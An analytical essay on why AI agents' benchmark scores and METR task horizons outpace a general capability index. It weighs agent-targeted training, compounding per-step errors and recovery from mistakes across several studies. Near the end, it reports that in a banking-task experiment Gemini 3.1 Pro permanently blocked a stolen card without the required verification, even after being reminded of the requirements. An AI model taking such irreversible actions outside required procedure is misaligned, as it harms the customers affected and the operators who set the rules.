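*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes one such run. Its authors work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 required changing a real code repository, and the other 700 required producing something in a command-line environment. The model never saw the tests for the requested work, so it had to decide for itself what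 to check. For the repository tasks, the reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

Partial credit matters because the algorithm learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. The model tried each task eight times. If it has a 5% chance of fully solving a task on each attempt, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts fail, and pass-or-fail grading then gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. With partial credit, the algorithm can still learn which failures came closest.

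Developers also train models for agent tasks at earlier stages. The text that base models learn from contains almost no examples of agents at work, so some developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the final stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings et al., 2026) describes adding this stage to two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Most of the midtraining data was whole code repositories and records of how programmers had changed them, and about 10% was recordings of agents at work.

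### What agent training does to the residual

Suppose a training run raises general capability by g index points and also adds s logits of skill that only agent tasks require. On an agent benchmark with slope a, the log-odds of success rise by

a·g + s

The index predicts the first term, so the residual rises by s. With a slope of 0.1, a run that raises general capability by 5 points and a run that adds only 0.5 logits of agent skill both raise the agent score by 0.5 logits, but only the second raises the residual, also by 0.5. Only scores on other benchmarks can show which happened.

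Epoch's index would hide part of the second gain, because it includes agent benchmarks.

A single training run raises the residual once, so the residual will keep growing only if developers keep adding agent skill faster than general capability. This may become expensive. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a technical report on a small model, found that the model's score on a test of agent potential rose with the logarithm of the amount of agent midtraining data, up to 340 billion tokens. Each doubling of the data therefore raised the score by about the same amount, so steady growth in agent skill from this source would need exponential growth in data. Singhal and colleagues saw a similar flattening on SWE-bench Verified, where the first 100 billion of 500 billion tokens produced 3.4 of the 3.8 points gained. But scores on a version with several programming languages kept rising throughout.

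### The same model with and without agent training

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two copies of one model that differ only in their agent training. The table combines the two studies. The Nemotron models received the same fine-tuning after midtraining.

| Model and added training | Benchmark | Without | With | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% | 0.16 |
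| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% | 0.29 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 35.5% | 0.16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 74.3% | 0.07 |
| | DeepSWE | 11.7% | 15.7% | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, reinforcement learning | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.20 |
| | DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.53 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.79 |
| | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 1.85 |

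If the slope is between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 corresponds to 4 to 10 index points, or about three to eight months of growth at the index's recent pace. That gain came from a single pass through 1,700 tasks. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to only 1 to 2.5 points.

Some of these gains are less certain than they look. The Terminal-Bench baseline comes from another organisation's runs. On DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 26.5% in Mehta and colleagues' run, but the public leaderboard gives 31.0% for the same model and scaffold. That difference is almost as large as the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Marathon, the number of solved tasks rose from one to five out of 20. But scores rose on all six benchmarks they ran, which is unlikely to be chance.

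In an earlier experiment, Singhal and colleagues midtrained one copy of the Lightning model without the recordings of agents. After full fine-tuning, the copy with no midtraining scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the copy midtrained without the recordings scored 60.5%, and the copy midtrained with them scored 63.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the recordings, which were a tenth of the midtraining data, and much less came from giving the model more code to read.

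The residual depends on how much general ability changed, which neither study reports. Singhal and colleagues did monitor general benchmarks, and they describe a trade-off in choosing the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). A high rate favoured agent skills, while a low one favoured keeping general abilities. They used the high rate for the smaller model and the low one for the larger. To limit forgetting, they also reused old pretraining data for a fifth of the midtraining data. If general ability falls while agent scores rise, both changes increase the residual.

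### What base models already show

Part of the difference between agents exists before any reinforcement learning. Base models can't follow instructions well enough to complete agent tasks, so *APTBench* turns recordings of agents into questions. For example, a base model gets the first steps of a software repair and has to choose the next step or write the next command. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8 on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B, which is about the same size, averaged 24.3. GLM-4.5-Air scored about 20% higher than Llama 4 Scout, which is also about the same size.

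*APTBench* attributes these gaps to pretraining data that some developers had optimised for agents. But models of equal size can differ greatly in general ability, and a generally better model would also score higher here without special agent data. Some scores also reflect formatting problems. GLM-4.5 scored exactly zero at writing the next command in a repair, while the smaller model in its family scored 27%.

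*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has a more direct comparison, in which reasoning ability alone did not make the model a good agent. Its developers first focused on difficult reasoning problems and left out tool use. After the same introductory agent training, this version did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use data during pretraining closed much of the gap, and reinforcement learning then worked better.

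### Deep or contingent?

Burnham of Epoch AI finds support in the history of AI for both the deep world, in which one ability underlies the rest, and the contingent world, in which developers have to build each ability separately. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early language models fit the deep world because they learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

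Agent training is a good way to distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one. If the deep explanation is right, agent training should improve mathematics and science answers about as much as agent work, after adjusting for the tests' different slopes, whereas the contingent explanation predicts gains only on the tasks developers train on.

Some evidence shows that gains transfer to tasks and scaffolds not used in training. Mehta and colleagues report that their group had previously trained a model on long office tasks, with no software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The Kimi model also improved with two scaffolds it had never used in training. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce real software changes, and the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%.

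Under more lenient scoring, the mathematics gain shrinks to 2.8 points, from 70.9% for the original model to 73.7% for the trained one, so most of the improvement was probably in giving answers in the requested format. The training used a simpler reward than most agent training, based on how similar the model's code change was to the real one.

In two other studies, training on one kind of task did not reliably improve performance on others. *AgentRL* (2025) found that agents trained on a single task did well on it but their skills transferred poorly, while training on several tasks together gave more general skills. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training models on mathematics made them better at some other tasks and worse at others.

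The results fit something between the two. Training transfers between related tasks, and agent tasks seem to be more closely related to one another than to exam questions. Mehta and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When the untrained Kimi model failed a DeepSWE task, its median attempt still passed 86% of the target tests. It typically missed a requirement, tested too narrowly, broke something that had worked, or relied on an unchecked assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Avoiding them would help with office work as well as code, but would hardly help with a multiple-choice science question. If that is right, agent training should raise the agent residual, not only scores on benchmarks that resemble the training tasks. However, the researchers read only attempts at tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they chose cases where the training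 had worked.

Burnham considers the small "Claudiness" component only slight evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries, although developers might spend this way even if the skills transferred well.

### Claude, Gemini and their developers' priorities

If developers can train agent skill separately from general capability, their models' strengths should differ according to what each developer trained for. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports such a difference in Claude models, which have stayed ahead in software engineering relative to the general index, while their shortfall in mathematics has nearly closed.

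This pattern is hard to reconcile with a strictly deep world, because the mathematics deficit should never have appeared there. In a contingent world, the deficit probably shrank because Anthropic put more work into mathematics. But the steady software lead is evidence that the residual is large, not that it is growing. Epoch also measures each model against other models, so these gaps would not show an increase in agent training if every developer had made the same increase.

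Two mid-2025 models show that similar general scores can go with very different agent scores. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)* lists most of the scores in the table, and the index intervals come from Epoch's September 2026 data.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General index (90% interval) | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) |
| GPQA | 85% | 76% |
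| Mock AIME | 84% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22% | 11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 58% | 71% |
| 50% horizon, METR's first suite | 39 min | 80 min |

Epoch's page lists a horizon of 1 hour 40 minutes for Opus 4, which is the model's value on METR's newer suite. The page lists 38 minutes 44 seconds for Gemini, which matches the 39 minutes AIgazine reported before METR changed suites, so it probably mixes results from the two suites. The table uses the first suite for both models.

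On that suite, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 4.5 index points, so Gemini's 2.8-point lead predicts a horizon about 1.5 times as long as Claude's, or roughly two hours. Gemini's measured horizon was 1.7 doublings shorter than predicted, a gap equivalent to about 7.5 index points. AIgazine gives a 95% interval of 19 to 70 minutes for Gemini's horizon, and even 70 minutes would be 0.8 doublings below the prediction.

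Different training priorities are the most likely explanation for the gap, since Gemini was also behind on SWE-bench Verified and well ahead on mathematics and science. But the gap could partly reflect strengths of Gemini that are unrelated to agents. Its skill with images, for example, raises its general index and therefore the horizon that the index predicts.

The gap may have narrowed since. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same index (154.6 and 155.0) but horizons of about 6 and 12 hours. After allowing for the index, Gemini was about 0.9 doublings behind, down from 1.7. If the narrowing is real, Google's models had a positive residual trend while Anthropic's had none, as we would expect if Google was catching up on agent training. However, the intervals are wide enough that the whole change could be noise.

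### Do developers train on METR's kind of task?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, argues that METR's horizon measures what developers were already training for. The best models then had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, and the HCAST paper publicly describes each one. Many of the one-to-four-hour tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which OpenAI had said it was targeting with its Codex models. A developer could buy similar training tasks from a vendor, and solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

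In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were security contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model to hack, which would have lowered its horizon. This is speculation, but it shows how the choice of training topics could change a horizon without changing the ability to do long tasks.

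The post also claims that METR's curve-fitting almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that other curves give the same trend, which he attributed to the wide range of task lengths and the steady improvement in models' raw scores. The post's author accepted that the curve mattered little, but still considered the overlap in topics a serious problem. METR has since added tasks to its suite, which reduces the problem of having so few, but the topics are much the same.

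Developers want models that can write software and do machine learning because customers pay for these skills and the developers need them too. METR tests the same skills partly because they matter for the risks of autonomous AI. This overlap would exist even if no developer had ever looked at METR's tasks, so it isn't evidence of cheating, and the post doesn't claim that it is. Without cheating, a longer horizon would reflect a real gain in useful skills. Any positive residual would also be real, but it might not extend to other kinds of work.

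METR's tasks also resemble reinforcement learning environments, since both need to be self-contained and specified precisely enough for a program to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Agent training could therefore increase METR's time horizons more than it improves agents' everyday work.

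Private tasks can show whether a model has memorised the test, but not how widely its skills apply. After training, the Kimi model improved on three sets of tasks released after Surge AI had collected its training data (p = 0.004 for the three together). The model could not have seen these tasks, but most were still coding tasks with automatic graders. A developer can also raise scores on private tasks by training on similar ones.

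Tasks unlike anything in the training data would be more informative. If horizons on those tasks grew as fast relative to general capability as they do on METR's suite, agent training would be building a broad skill. Burnham proposes a similar, uncontaminated test of an unusual ability, but notes that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which abilities are unusual. The horizon of Tesla's driving software, an extreme case in METR's comparison across fields, doubled about every 20 months, against three months for Mock AIME. Fields with different developers and data can progress at different speeds, but a driving system is too unlike a language model to show what agent training does.

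A direct test would give agent training to one of two copies of a model, then run both on METR's tasks and a broad set of non-agent benchmarks. The change in the residual would be the effect of the training, unaffected by differences between developers or release dates. Mehta and colleagues already had such a pair of models, but they tested it on six coding benchmarks and no general ones.

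## Can general ability alone produce longer task horizons?

Scaffolds and agent-targeted training could both lengthen task horizons faster than general ability grows. The remaining explanation is a separate ability to complete long tasks. To judge whether we need that explanation, we have to know how much general ability alone could lengthen task horizons.

General ability alone could lengthen task horizons a great deal, because a small drop in the rate of mistakes greatly raises the chance of completing a long task. METR's data on how success falls with task length fit this account and don't clearly show that a separate ability has grown. If one has, the best candidate is recovery from mistakes, which ordinary tests predict poorly.

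### How small errors add up

Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that a model gets each step right with probability s, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is sⁿ, so the model succeeds half the time at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(s)

This gives 69 steps if the model gets 99% of steps right, 138 at 99.5% and 277 at 99.75%. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon. So if successive models halve their error rate at regular intervals, their horizons grow exponentially, even without any special skill at long tasks.

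Under Epoch's formula, when a model's capability C is far above a step's difficulty D, its chance of error is about exp(−a(C − D)), where a is the slope. This halves every ln(2)/a index points, which is 8.7 points with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 3.3 points with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled once for every 4.0 index points, which would require a slope of 0.17. That is between the two benchmarks' slopes, so general ability alone could have produced the growth. We can't conclude that it did, because the slope for a single step of agent work is unknown.

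Compounding also magnifies progress on tasks with many steps, as Lewis argued about HCAST.

| Error rate per step | Score on single steps | Score on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% |

The score on single steps rises by less than two points, while the score on long tasks rises by 65. The difference is much smaller in log-odds, where long tasks gain 3.1 logits and single steps gain 2.1. A benchmark of long chains therefore has a steeper slope than a benchmark of the same steps taken one at a time.

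Chaining steps together could explain much of the surprising gain on SWE-Bench Pro. The general index would need a slope of 0.28 to account for the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the tasks were chains of similar length and each step had a slope of 0.17, the benchmark's average slope over that range would be about 0.24.

### What would a separate ability change?

Real agents can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate e and repairs a share r of them, its rate of fatal mistakes is e(1 − r). The table shows the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time.

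| Error rate per step | Repairs none | Repairs half | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 138 | 693 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 277 | 1,386 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 554 | 2,772 |

If a model learns to fix 90% of its mistakes, its task horizon lengthens as much as if it made 90% fewer mistakes. A test that scores a single answer gives a model little chance to correct itself, so this skill could improve while the general factor barely moved. Horizons would then grow faster than the index predicts, producing a positive residual trend.

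The two accounts differ in three predictions that we can compare with data.

| | General ability alone | A growing long-task ability |
|---|---|---|
| Success against task length | Tasks of every length improve together, so the curve keeps its slope | The longest tasks improve most, so the slope becomes shallower |
| Recovery from mistakes | Ordinary tests predict it well | Models with equal test scores differ in it, and it improves faster than their scores |
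| Fields without agent training | Horizons grow in step with the index | Horizons grow faster than the index |

Agent-targeted training would also make horizons grow faster than the index, but mainly in the fields that developers train on.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applied the compounding argument to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

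This model has only one number per agent, so it predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also drew the decay curve over METR's results for six agents. It fitted some better than METR's own curve and others worse, and he judged the two about equal overall. He preferred his because it has one free parameter instead of two, but he did no formal test.

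The half-life model's errors aren't random, however. Its constant failure rate implies that 80% horizons are 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. Real success rates fall more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

The model fits people even less well. They completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The human results also combine people of different skill, and the better ones make up a growing share of those who succeed as tasks get longer, which would produce the same pattern.

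A constant failure rate also doesn't fit tasks where one difficult step affects success far more than length does. Suppose a task has 100 easy steps, each of which the agent gets right 99.9% of the time, and one difficult step that it gets right half the time. The agent succeeds 45% of the time. Doubling the number of easy steps lowers its success rate to 41%, whereas the half-life model predicts 20%.

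### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most models, compared with 0.37 for people.

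A falling failure rate could mean that agents settle into a task or repair their early mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord pointed out in 2025. In a hypothetical mixture, half of the tasks might have a half-life of four hours and the other half a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks | Constant rate, matched at one hour |
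|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

Every task here has a constant failure rate. The combined curve flattens only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind of task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that no success curve of METR's kind can rule out a failure rate that stays constant or even rises within each task. Repeated attempts provide the missing information. If each task has a constant failure rate, an agent should be as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a one-hour task as on one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. The success curve for pairs of attempts would then be the ordinary curve shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift would be larger if the failure rate falls within tasks and smaller if it rises.

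Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, with 41,629 runs on the old task suite and 24,008 on the new one. No model had a 95% interval entirely above one doubling, so there is no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median shift was 0.39 doublings on the old suite and 0.52 on the new one. Taken at face value, these shifts mean that the models become more likely to fail as a task goes on, which would happen if early mistakes caused later ones.

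That reading depends on several untested assumptions, including that easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strong models on the new suite had an interval entirely below one doubling. A shift below one doubling could also mean that difficulty for AI rises faster than human working time.

Varying the length of the same kind of task avoids some of these problems. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on several families of adjustable-length tasks. Success fell roughly geometrically with length, as the compounding argument predicts. It fell fastest in the cipher family, where one wrong edit near the start invalidates everything after it. Task structure seemed to matter almost as much as the model's ability.

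### Has the slope changed since 2024?

To tell whether long-task ability has grown, we need to compare a curve's shape across generations of models, not just at one date.

The parameter k seems to have changed very little. Ord notes that it stayed near 0.6 as models improved, and that the progress came from changes in the other parameter, λ, which lowered the failure rate at every point. If agents were acquiring whatever lets people do relatively well on very long tasks, we would expect k to drift towards the human value of 0.37. However, Zhao gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9, which is wide enough to hide a modest drift.

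METR's own curves support the same conclusion. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, so the slope must have changed little. A shared slope also predicts results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes do, which suggests that models' slopes differ little.

Recent Claude models are a possible exception, because they have long 50% horizons but unremarkable 80% horizons, as a shallower slope would produce. Ord therefore expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a value of k closer to that of humans, and was puzzled to find it was about the same as other models'. METR's experiment with Opus 4.6 suggests that a few failures on very easy tasks can create such a gap between the two horizons.

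A constant slope is evidence mainly against a separate ability that helps most on the longest tasks. It doesn't prove that general ability alone lengthened task horizons, because a separate ability that helped equally at every task length would shift the whole curve without changing its shape.

### Can ordinary questions predict agent scores?

If general ability is enough, tests without tools should predict how well a model works as an agent. *PACE* tested this with 14 models, 19 non-agent benchmarks and four agent benchmarks, all run in the same scaffold. For each agent benchmark, the researchers selected 100 non-agent questions, favoring those that ranked models in the same order as the agent benchmark did and those that captured the main differences between models. They then predicted each model's agent score using data from the other 13 models.

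| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests for reported bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The small error on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence than it looks. Lasso regression, a simpler method, also missed by only 2.8 points on average there, even though it ranked the models almost at random, with a correlation of 0.15. The models' scores must be close together, so almost any reasonable guess would be nearly right. The rank correlations are better evidence, but they are unstable with only 14 models. When the researchers removed a step that allows for noise in the agent scores, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified fell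 from 0.67 to 0.39.

SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, yet 63 of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it came from two visual benchmarks, one of puzzles and one about web pages. The puzzles probably separate strong models from weak ones rather than measure skill at repairing software, which is what we would expect if a general factor drives agent scores. The questions may also help predict scores by identifying a model's developer. Eleven of the 14 models had a close relative among the others, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so questions that Claude models tend to answer in the same way could help predict how a Claude model would do as an agent.

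Ordinary tests predict agent scores much less well among models of similar strength. In *APTBench*, the base versions of six models all scored 86 to 88 on the academic test MMLU, but the finished models were up to 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The general factor could therefore drive growth in agent scores and still leave large differences between models released at about the same time.

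*PACE* also can't show whether those differences have grown, because its models all date from about the same period and the researchers never used older models to predict newer ones. If there were a positive residual trend, such predictions would be too low, and by more each year. The researchers do expect errors to rise for models trained in new ways, and they recommend refitting the method regularly.

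### Planning, action and recovery

Guo and colleagues also asked what a model's behaviour as an agent adds to its test scores when predicting its average reward. They used the same models, banking tasks and held-out families.

| Information used | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Average reward of the other families | 8.5 |
| Seven test scores | 6.9 |
| Seven grades for operations such as planning and recovery | 4.8 |
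| Both | 4.6 |

Test scores reduced the error by 18%, while grades for the models' operations reduced it by 43%. Adding test scores to the grades made little difference, and it raised the error from 4.8 to 6.1 when the researchers chose the settings separately for each family.

The comparison favors the grades over the tests because the grades and the rewards come from the same runs. An agent that chooses the wrong action gets a low grade for choosing actions and usually a low reward too, so the grades partly measure the outcome. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that agent work depends on something the tests miss. A fair test would grade the operations on some tasks and use those grades to predict the rewards on others.

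The predictions for the separate operations avoid this problem, because the tests and the banking runs are independent. Compared with predicting the simple average, using test scores reduced the squared error by 44% for choosing actions, 41% for planning, 17.5% for recovery and 15% for knowing when to stop. Models with similar test scores differed greatly in recovery, as the account with a separate ability predicts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 20 points higher on recovery than predicted, and GPT-5.5 scored 15 points lower.

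These gaps did not hold up when the researchers split the tasks into two groups. For recovery, the gaps in the two groups had a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.80 for keeping track of progress. Across 20 other splits, the median correlation for recovery was 0.20. An agent can show recovery only after making a mistake that it has a chance to fix, so each model's score depends on which mistakes it happened to make. Recovery may be hard to predict because it is a separate ability, or because banking tasks measure it badly.

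Two further experiments by Guo and colleagues raise doubts about the simple compounding argument. If one bad step ruins an otherwise sound run, correcting that step should rescue it. The researchers restored saved runs of three models, corrected or damaged one piece of their work, and let them continue. In 12 of 17 groups of cases, the average reward did not change. Correcting a tool's name rescued one run, but did not rescue it when they repeated the experiment. Probably, the failing runs contained several problems or the models made new mistakes after the correction.

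The compounding argument also treats mistakes as random, but some recur on every attempt. The researchers had three models continue several times from identical points in a task. When a customer's card was stolen, Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked it without the required verification in all three attempts, and again in all three when reminded to check the requirements first. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 never did. A mistake that recurs every time is a gap in the model's skills. Such gaps would also help explain why repeated attempts at METR's tasks so often have the same outcome.

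### Do successful agents work differently?

A separate long-task ability might show up in how agents work, such as whether they make plans and return to them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for stable habits in published runs by 80 models using 50 scaffolds. The researchers sampled 27,803 of the 345,667 runs and had an AI model label what the agent did at each step. They also measured the kinds of words each agent used. After adjusting for task and scaffold, they kept the 79 of 318 features that were stable within a task, similar across tasks and different between models.

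Factor analysis reduced these features to six factors. Two describe actions, namely how often a model states a plan and how much it analyses its observations before acting. The other four describe style, such as how often a model writes "we" and "please".

Only planning correlated positively with success, at 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in success between models. Planning also correlated with release date, at 0.42. Newer models plan more and succeed more, but they are also more capable in general, and the researchers did not adjust for general ability. If general ability had a correlation of 0.42 with planning, as release date does, and 0.9 with success, planning and success would have a correlation of 0.38 even if planning had no effect.

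Results for individual models are also evidence against planning as the missing ability. OpenAI's o3 is among the models that planned least, yet its task horizon was almost exactly what its general index predicted. Claude models are among those that planned most, and they tend to exceed their predicted horizons. But the difference in planning may be misleading, because OpenAI keeps much of its models' reasoning private, and they may make plans that don't appear in the published runs.

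### Fields without agent training

General ability should help with every kind of long task, including those no developer has trained on. Results from different fields fit this prediction less well than METR's curves fit the prediction about slopes.

The clearest conflict is between OpenAI's own research tasks and cyber tasks. By Naam's reading, the horizon on the research tasks stayed flat from January to July 2026, while cyber scores rose faster than the index predicted over part of that period. Compounding can explain why a small general gain becomes a large gain on long tasks, but it can't easily explain a large gain in one field and none in another. Training aimed at particular fields can explain that difference, as can differences in how well each set of tasks measures progress.

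A broad ability to do long tasks does not easily explain the same results, because it should have lengthened the horizon on research tasks too. It should also include learning from earlier mistakes, which models barely did in Epoch's board-game test.

The studies that predict agent scores can't settle the question, because three of the four agent benchmarks in *PACE* involve software and all of Guo and colleagues' tasks come from banking.
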